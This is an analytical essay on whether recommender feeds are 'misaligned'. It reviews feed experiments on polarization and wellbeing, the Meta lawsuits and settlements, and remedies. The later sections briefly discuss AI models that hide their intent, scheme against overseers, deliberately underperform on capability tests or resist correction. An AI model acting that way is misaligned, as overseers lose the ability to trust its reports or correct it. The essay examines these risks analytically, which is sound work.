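The best-known experiments on whole feeds date from the 2020 American election, when academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, report that this reduced users' engagement and substantially changed the political content they saw, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, list three related experiments from the same project, which minimized reshared posts, showed fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, or removed political advertisements. None reduced polarization.

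These null results count against the simple claim that ranking by engagement makes people hate each other and that switching to chronological order fixes this. They don't show that ranking has no effect. The experiments changed what some people saw for at most a few months, while everyone else kept writing posts for ranked feeds. Participants had also used the ranked feed for years before the experiments, so any effect on them might already have happened.

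Gauthier and colleagues tested this last possibility on X in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could switch the algorithm on for those users.

Switching the algorithm on raised users' engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. This seems to be partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. A study that only switches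 the algorithm off can therefore miss the effect of switching it on.

Even so, neither change had a significant effect on wellbeing or on affective polarization, which is hostility towards the other party rather than disagreement with its policies. People also didn't change which party they identified with. The shift in opinions matters, but it isn't a failure by any of these standards. A critic who objects to it needs another standard, perhaps that a feed shouldn't change its readers' politics without their knowledge.

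The estimates for switching the algorithm on come from only about 1,200 people, all of whom had been using a chronological feed instead of X's default, so others might react differently. X has also replaced most of its ranking system since then.

### Changing which posts rise

Researchers can use a browser extension to rearrange what the algorithm delivers instead of removing the algorithm. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X with 1,256 users in the summer of 2024 (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; later version in *Science*, 2025). A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. After three days without changes, the extension altered feeds for a week, moving these posts down for some users and adding more of them for others.

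People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. While scrolling, the first group reported about five points less anger on another 100-point scale, and the second group about five points more. Piccardi and colleagues found no difference in emotions at the end, however. Engagement didn't change significantly in either experiment.

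This is good evidence that the posts in a feed can affect hostility within days, but weaker evidence against ranking by engagement. Hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than other political posts, although political posts as a whole attracted more than non-political ones. An algorithm that promotes political posts because they attract engagement may therefore promote hostile ones too, but the experiment didn't test whether pursuing engagement harder would raise the share of hostile posts.

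Stray and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind, with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 election. They compared the platforms' usual rankings with five alternatives. One moved constructive posts up, and a second also moved toxic posts down. A third challenged political stereotypes, a fourth favoured political posts likely to appeal to both parties, and a fifth added reliable news.

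Together, the five alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues point out that American polarization has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so a reduction of this size would undo two and a half years of growth. The comparison is a little generous, since nobody knows whether the change would last as long as the trend has. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones, so changing the feed on phones too might have a larger effect.

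The effects on time spent were tiny and mixed. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit but rose by 19 seconds on X. If X's ranking had already maximized time on the site, outsiders could hardly have increased it by rearranging the feed. So at least on X, polarization could be reduced without reducing engagement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about proxies concerns a process that has maximized its proxy, which X's feed apparently hadn't done.

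Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The ranking that added news reduced polarization more than any other alternative, but it also worsened reported experience the most. It had no significant effect on what people knew about the news. People who want feeds to calm political hostility would judge that ranking differently from people who want feeds that users enjoy.

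### Wellbeing

Researchers most often measure social media's effect on wellbeing by paying people to leave it. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) did this before the 2020 election in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*. People who deactivated Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only the first week. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations. An experiment before the 2018 midterm elections had found a gain of 0.09 from four weeks without Facebook.

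These gains are small, but they suggest that some people use Facebook even though they would feel better without it. That can't happen in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where system 2 knows what an average visit is worth and avoids an app that isn't worth visiting. Real users may misjudge what a visit is worth, or stay because their friends do.

Deactivation is a poor test of ranking because someone who leaves Facebook loses the advertisements, the arguments and the family news along with the algorithm. Experiments that change only the ranking have mostly found no effect on wellbeing. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change when they switched the algorithm on or off, and the five alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested did not, taken together, improve users' wellbeing. Lerman attributes rising mental health problems partly to functional misalignment. For that to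 fit these results, the harm would have to develop over a longer period than the experiments covered, or affect a more vulnerable group than they studied.

By contrast, one recent trial found that hiding toxic content worsened users' mental health. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) studied 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit, and hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group of them for six weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and depression got worse by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of harmless posts from another group had no such effect, which makes it unlikely that people were just reacting to a disrupted feed.

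Loneliness rose too, by 0.34 standard deviations. The damage was greater for people whose feeds came mainly from peers than for those who mostly saw large accounts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that toxic posts also tell people what those around them are arguing about. For example, if someone's friends insult each other for a week over a football manager, a filter that hides the insults leaves that person out of the conversation.

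The trial's sample was small for such a surprising result, and it measured effects only on the people reading, not on the people under attack. Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing in a much larger sample, although they pushed toxic posts down in only one of their five rankings and didn't hide them. But if the trial's result is right, it is a problem for critics of engagement. Earlier research had found that hiding toxic posts also reduces engagement, so engagement and readers' mental health would have fallen together rather than moved in opposite directions.

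When Vendrov and Nixon proposed aligning recommenders as a cause to work on, they wrote that feeds were extremely addictive and had side effects including damaged relationships and political radicalization. In October 2021 they added to the essay that the evidence for concrete harms caused by recommenders was "quite weak and speculative", but maintained that their main argument didn't depend much on that evidence.

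Vendrov and Nixon estimated from company figures that people spend about 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million person-years each year. They assumed that better recommendations would make that time 1 percent better, in which case the world loses the equivalent of a million years of healthy life annually. They said this total could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

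### The sleep reminders in numbers

A Chinese short-video platform's campaign to reduce late-night use is different because the company had a definite aim and the outcome went against it. The platform ran the experiment for about a week in spring 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between one and five in the morning, the software added a small bonus to these videos' scores for a randomly chosen tenth of users. It stopped adding the bonus for each user once it had shown them one of the videos.

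*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* compares 100,000 users eligible for the bonus with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the eligible users' late-night use was 14.75 percent higher and their total use 2.18 percent higher. Eight weeks after the campaign ended, their late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher. Yet only 18 percent of them had received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the other group.

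That is a surprisingly large effect for one extra video. According to the researchers, the recommender had been showing some people celebrity entertainment too rarely to detect that they liked it. The rest of the feed changed too. In the following weeks, users eligible for the bonus saw nearly 4 percent more videos about games, for instance, and about 2.4 percent fewer about books. Live-streams, which the ranking change didn't affect, gained no viewers, so the campaign doesn't seem to have made people more interested in the app in general.

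Better matching worked against the campaign's aim, and the effect was large. It may still have given users more of what they wanted, since they were getting more of what they chose to watch. The experiment recorded how long people used the app, but not how they slept or whether they were glad to have stayed up. By Kleinberg and colleagues' reasoning, longer sessions alone can't show whether users got what they wanted.

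### Which mismatches the evidence supports

The cleanest test of an objective mismatch would change only the weight on engagement, but none of these experiments did that. The closest substitute is to compare an engagement-based feed with a chronological one.

| Standard | Effect of the engagement-based feed, compared with a chronological one | Objective mismatch? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preference, all posts | 0.06 standard deviations better (Twitter, 2023) | Not shown |
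| Stated preference, political posts | 0.18 standard deviations worse (Twitter, 2023) | Shown, but small |
| Wellbeing | No significant change (X, 2023) | No harm shown; possibly the milder kind |
| Affective polarization | Opinion of the other side 0.17 standard deviations worse right after reading (Twitter, 2023); no significant change over several weeks (Facebook and Instagram, 2020; X, 2023) | Shown right after reading, but not for lasting hostility |

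Wellbeing is the hardest to classify, because an objective mismatch includes cases where the standard merely fails to improve. On X, engagement rose without a detectable improvement in wellbeing, which fits this milder kind of mismatch. But seven weeks with a different feed may be too short to change people's life satisfaction, so a small gain or loss could have gone unnoticed. A lack of improvement is weaker evidence of a mismatch for polarization. Few people expect a feed to make them fonder of their opponents, so a feed that leaves hostility unchanged has not failed by the usual standard.

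Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. The US feed experiments recruited mainly adults, while many of the strongest complaints concern teenagers. For adults, the clearest mismatch so far is that Twitter's algorithm in 2023 chose political tweets that users wanted somewhat less than the ones they would have seen in a chronological feed. Changing which posts people see can shift their feelings about the other party by about two degrees on a 100-degree scale. Twitter's algorithm also worsened readers' opinion of the other side right after they read its tweets, but the experiments that compared ranked and chronological feeds over several weeks found no significant effect on these feelings.

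## What follows from the word for blame, remedies and forecasts

The experiments on feeds mostly recruited adults, but the biggest lawsuits over feeds have been about children. Suppose a fourteen-year-old girl stays up most nights scrolling, and her father says the algorithm is misaligned with her. He probably cares less about what the word means than about who is responsible and what would help. He may also wonder whether more capable AI will be worse.

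### Who is to blame

"The algorithm is misaligned" doesn't mention any people. LaCroix and colleagues warn that describing systems as agents rather than tools makes it harder to say who is accountable and obscures the decisions behind a failure. In everyday life an agent is usually someone we can hold responsible, so a listener who takes the feed for an agent may not look for anyone else. But somebody at X decided that its feed should count a predicted reply ten times as much as a predicted like.

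LaCroix and his colleagues also connect the newer vocabulary with a change in practice. Developers used to talk of debugging a program before releasing it widely, but now they often manage a large system's behaviour after release. Unlike "misaligned", "bug" suggests that someone should have fixed the fault earlier.

Calling a system misaligned can also direct attention to people's decisions. A critic who says that a ranking formula is misaligned with teenagers' interests is complaining about something that people wrote and could rewrite, and she doesn't have to show that they meant any harm. How much they are to blame is a separate question that depends partly on what they knew. In Korinek and Balwit's example, Mark leaves his recommender running after he finds out that it has polarized politics. He is then more to blame than he was before, although the mismatch is the same.

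None of the four readings of "misaligned" excuses the company. If only things that try can be misaligned, the father has used the wrong word, and his complaint should be about the people who built the feed. If he was speaking figuratively, or meant a mismatch, those people still chose the formula. He could make this clear by saying "the company's formula" instead of "the algorithm".

### How courts and regulators put it

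A trial in Los Angeles shows how a court can separate a faulty design from a bad motive. K.G.M., the 20-year-old plaintiff, said that using social media as a child had addicted her and worsened her mental health. According to Fortune (2026), TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google's YouTube as defendants.

In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), dated 25 March, the jurors found that Meta was "negligent in the design or operation of Instagram". They also found that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M., and that Meta knew or should have known that the design or operation was likely to be dangerous to minors. They made the same findings about YouTube in a separate form.

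A juror could answer yes to all of these without believing that anyone wanted to hurt K.G.M., or that the software wanted anything. Motives came up in a separate question, about whether the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. The jurors decided that the companies had acted with malice. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) reports that they awarded $3 million in compensation, 70 percent of it from Meta, and another $3 million as punishment. The court's wording therefore allowed jurors to find a design fault without malice, although this jury found both, and the question of malice was about the companies.

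There was also a legal reason to talk about design. Section 230, a provision of American law, largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and the Daily Journal describes the verdict as a shift away from claims about content. So the wording is weak evidence about how jurors would naturally describe a feed. The verdict also doesn't show that a particular ranking formula was at fault, since "design or operation" can also cover features such as notifications and endless scrolling.

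In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026)), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)). The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect children from exploitation on its platforms. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026) treats the two cases together as claims about harm to minors. A New Mexico judgment of nearly $1 billion against Meta followed in August, according to the privacy group EPIC.

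The largest case ended in a settlement on 26 August 2026, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Texas separately announced more than $1 billion (JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026)). The states had alleged that Meta designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children, knew the risks and hid them. Brian Schwalb, the District's attorney general, said in a statement quoted by News From The States that "Meta intentionally exploited kids for profit", attributing the intention to the company rather than its algorithm. Meta denied the allegations, and because it settled, no jury decided whether they were true.

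European regulators can act without accusing anyone of malice. The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires very large platforms to assess and reduce serious risks that arise from the design or functioning of their services, including their algorithms. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Act against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta that May, partly over addictive design. In February 2026, the Commission took the preliminary view that TikTok's design broke the law, citing endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations. TikTok disputed this view, which is not final.

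### Remedies for a mismatch

The right remedy for an objective mismatch in a feed depends on where the mismatch comes from. If the feed gives comments too much weight, engineers can lower that weight quickly. If none of the model's predictions tracks what users value, the company has to collect new data, such as survey answers. And if the company earns more when children stay up late, it may keep using the old metric even after finding a better one.

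Companies often give users controls, but few people use them. Vendrov and Nixon pointed out that Facebook let people choose which friends' posts to rank higher, and that almost nobody did because it took too much effort. During the Oakland trial, the states questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a feature that nudged teenagers to close the app. They accused him of praising it in public when very few teenagers used it, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*. Vendrov and Nixon would prefer a recommender that people could talk to. A user might say she wants to get fitter or see her friends more, and the software would adjust its recommendations slightly.

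The settlement relies more on defaults. NPR reports that users under 18 will have a two-hour limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and that only a parent can lift either. Meta must also hide like counts on minors' posts and offer young users a feed that isn't personalized.

Most of these terms don't change the ranking formula. They resemble the restrictions that Holmstrom and Milgrom suggested for jobs where the important part is hard to measure. A time limit reduces the harm a bad formula can do to the fourteen-year-old without anyone having to work out what a good one would be. But it restricts learning the guitar for two hours as much as arguing with strangers for two hours.

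Under the terms, if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar rules, the two-hour limit falls to one hour and Meta pays more. Meta's chief legal officer said that the framework could succeed only if other platforms followed. That claim serves Meta's interests, but it may also be true, since teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can open TikTok. The boards Critch imagined had the same problem when each wanted the others to slow down.

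The money alone probably won't change much. Meta will pay this group of states up to $17 billion over ten years, or about $1.7 billion a year, and its profit in one recent quarter was around $16 billion. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told NPR that the sum would not hurt Meta badly. She also thought that some of the changes to the platforms would have been hard to achieve through legislation.

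### Remedies for something that resists

All of these remedies depend on the software not working against them. That is a reasonable assumption for a ranker like X's, but less so for a capable agent with the wrong goals.

If staff penalize clickbait, writers may look for ways round the penalty, but the ranker won't, whereas an agent might. Jha and colleagues describe the worry that if developers train a language model not to write down objectionable reasoning, the model may keep its undesirable behaviour and learn to hide its intent.

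| Remedy | Feed with an objective mismatch | Agent that may resist correction |
|---|---|---|
| New weights or a new reward | Changes the ranking directly | May change how the agent behaves in training but not what it wants |
| Surveys of users | Supply a better proxy, though still a proxy | Less reliable if the agent can influence the answers |
| User controls | Help if people use them | Help only if the agent respects them |
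| Changed business incentives | Give the company a reason to choose a better metric | Make developers more careful but don't change an existing agent's goals |
| Tests the system can't recognize, and limits on what it can reach | Mostly unnecessary for a simple ranker | Among the main protections |

A company, unlike its ranker, can resist correction. It can lobby against a rule, keep its research secret or advertise a safety feature that hardly anyone uses. Some of the settlement's terms make sense only for an organization that might do such things. An independent auditor will have broad access to information and the right to talk to the attorneys general, and an injunction bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. So the father may be right to expect resistance, though it would come from the company rather than the ranker.

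The choice of word matters less for remedies than it first seems. Someone who thinks feeds are misaligned in the same sense as a scheming model could still see that changing a formula is enough to fix a feed but not a scheming model. But an official who didn't know which kind of system was meant could order the wrong tests.

### When one kind of alignment sets back another

Remedies may conflict even when people agree on what to fix. Jha and colleagues argue that a measure can promote alignment in one sense and set it back in another. Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims from its training data. Someone worried about misinformation will want its developers to make it more accurate, but someone worried about an AI takeover may hesitate, because a more accurate model may also understand its own situation better. That could help it scheme against its overseers or deliberately do badly on tests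 of its abilities.

Flattery raises a similar problem. Developers could make a chatbot flatter people less by giving it better access to established facts, so it can contradict users who are wrong. This might help people keep using their own judgment. But it might also make the model more aware of its situation, and it would give the developer more influence over what users believe.

Doing a task well can also conflict with avoiding harm. Developers may train a model to score higher on mathematics and find that it makes up facts more often. Jha and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which made up facts at higher rates than GPT-4.5.

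It is less clear how serious these conflicts are. Jha and colleagues leave open how far reducing a model's errors also makes it better at scheming, and they agree that some measures, such as filtering the training data, can serve several ideals at once. The conflict with preventing a takeover hardly arises for an ordinary ranker, because better predictions of who will comment on a parking complaint don't bring X's software any closer to scheming. The conflict is more of a concern for Vendrov and Nixon's conversational recommender, which would have to understand a user's long-term goals and know a lot about her life to help her reach them. That understanding could also make it better at manipulating her.

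### Does work on feeds help with advanced AI?

Vendrov and Nixon thought the strongest argument for improving feeds was that it would help people align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They listed several problems that feeds and AGI share, including learning from limited human feedback, understanding what people say they want, and resisting manipulation. Feeds have billions of users, so researchers could find out quickly which ideas work.

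They guessed that solving the problem for recommenders would solve between 1 and 10 percent of the problem for AGI. The careers charity 80,000 Hours had estimated that doubling the effort on AI risk, then about $10 million a year, would reduce the risk by about 1 percent. They multiplied the two estimates and got a 0.01 to 0.1 percent reduction in risk from solving the problem for recommenders. Vendrov had very low confidence that the numbers meant anything, and both could imagine the true share of the AGI problem being 0.1 percent or 90 percent.

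Some of the shared problems are less alike than they look. Intelligence agencies and marketers constantly attack feeds, so a feed is a demanding test of whether software can withstand outsiders. In the takeover scenarios, though, the system itself is the adversary, and a feed's success against every spammer is little evidence about whether an agent is hiding its aims. The problem of human feedback is more alike in the two cases, because a company can misread a click on a video and a thumbs-up for a chatbot's answer in much the same way.

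So far, though, some of the influence seems to have run the other way. Ouyang and colleagues developed their method of training on human feedback for language models, not feeds, and X later built its ranker from a language model's code. These are only two cases, but they don't suggest that feeds have been the main testing ground.

Vendrov and Nixon also saw ways their proposal could do harm. A company able to reduce anger in a feed could also increase it. A partly successful system might suppress anger that people have good reason to feel, for instance about a genocide. People who came to trust their feeds might wrongly conclude that AI in general was safe and hand over more decisions to it. Companies would add to this risk if they announced that they had "aligned" their recommenders.

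### From harmful feeds to dangerous agents

A more pessimistic forecast also starts from feeds. The argument is that companies couldn't align even a simple ranking program, so they will surely fail with something much more capable.

Part of the argument also applies to advanced AI. Its developers have to use measurable proxies too, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about incomplete proxies applies to any process that optimizes one far enough. AI companies also have similar reasons to keep a profitable metric and to worry about rivals who won't change theirs. If the states' allegations are true, Meta knew about risks to children for years before a court made it act. That would be a reason to doubt that an AI company will always correct a known fault promptly, whatever kind of system it sells.

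But the forecast holds only if the trained system also has goals of its own, can plan, and gains something by resisting correction. Feeds provide almost no evidence for any of this. Rewarding the wrong thing doesn't necessarily produce a model that has it as a goal, and an ordinary ranker has never had a meaningful chance to resist correction, so the evidence has to come from studying agents.

The claim that feeds have done great harm is also weaker than the argument implies, at least for adults, since most measured effects are small or absent. But this is little reason for optimism about capable agents, because a ranker that can only reorder posts would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe however bad its objective was.

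### What feeds suggest about chatbots

Chatbots are a closer comparison to recommender systems than a future superintelligence is. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* argues that chatbot developers are repeating a mistake that recommender companies made with clicks. They train chatbots largely on immediate reactions, such as ratings of a conversation or choices between two answers. The paper uses "alignment myopia" to mean focusing on these preferences and giving too little attention to what happens to people over months or years.

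Suppose a student uses a chatbot for her chemistry homework. One version gives her the answers, and another gives her hints and makes her do the work. She may rate the first version higher but do worse in the exam after using it. Training on her ratings would favour the version that teaches her less, and she might learn even less as it got better at earning high ratings. That would be an objective mismatch whether or not the chatbot was trying to please her.

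The paper collects evidence of such delayed harms. A year-long study of cancer specialists found that AI made them more productive at first, but that their expertise gradually declined. Other research suggests that flattering chatbots make people less willing to accept responsibility for a quarrel or to repair the relationship. There is also evidence that AI companions can reduce loneliness, and that rehearsing a difficult conversation with a chatbot can give someone more confidence in the real one. The paper doesn't claim that training methods are the only cause of the harms.

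Recommender feeds show that measuring over a longer period isn't enough if the company still measures the wrong thing. A chatbot company that counted whether people came back, as recommender companies mostly do, could reward dependence. A student may cancel her subscription once she has learned chemistry, but if she never learns it, she has to return every evening. OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o came from much shorter-term signals, but a model that made people depend on it could do well on retention for years.

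It would be better to measure what happens when the chatbot isn't there. A company could give the two versions to random groups of students and compare their end-of-year exam results. This would be slow, and the paper points out that diaries and long-running surveys are hard to run on a large scale. The results also tend to arrive after developers have finished the model, and the company might have replaced both versions by the time the exams were marked.

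Even this test would miss some effects. The paper reports growing evidence that AI makes people's ideas more alike, and speculation that people who get answers on demand will contribute less to shared knowledge. If chemistry students everywhere stopped writing explanations for each other online, both groups in the experiment would have fewer to read, so comparing them could miss the loss completely.

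The history of feeds is also a reason not to assume the worst, since experiments supported only some of the complaints about them. Claims about chatbots need the same kind of testing. Researchers have warned of some of the harms in the paper but have not yet measured them.

It is also not obvious that a chatbot should always serve a person's long-term interests over what she asks for. A nurse finishing a night shift may want the chatbot to write a letter to her landlord, and have no wish to get better at writing letters. The paper asks developers to state whose welfare they are optimizing for, over what period and by which values. It doesn't propose replacing immediate preferences with one fixed idea of welfare, because people and cultures disagree about what a good life is.

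Unlike a feed, a chatbot can agree to give the student only hints when she says she wants to learn. If it then gives her the answer because answers get better ratings, people can reasonably ask whether it was trying to help her, a question that hardly arose with X's ranker. For a chatbot, a mismatch between ratings and learning may be only part of the problem, and someone who calls it misaligned may have to say whether they mean its training signal, its motives or both.
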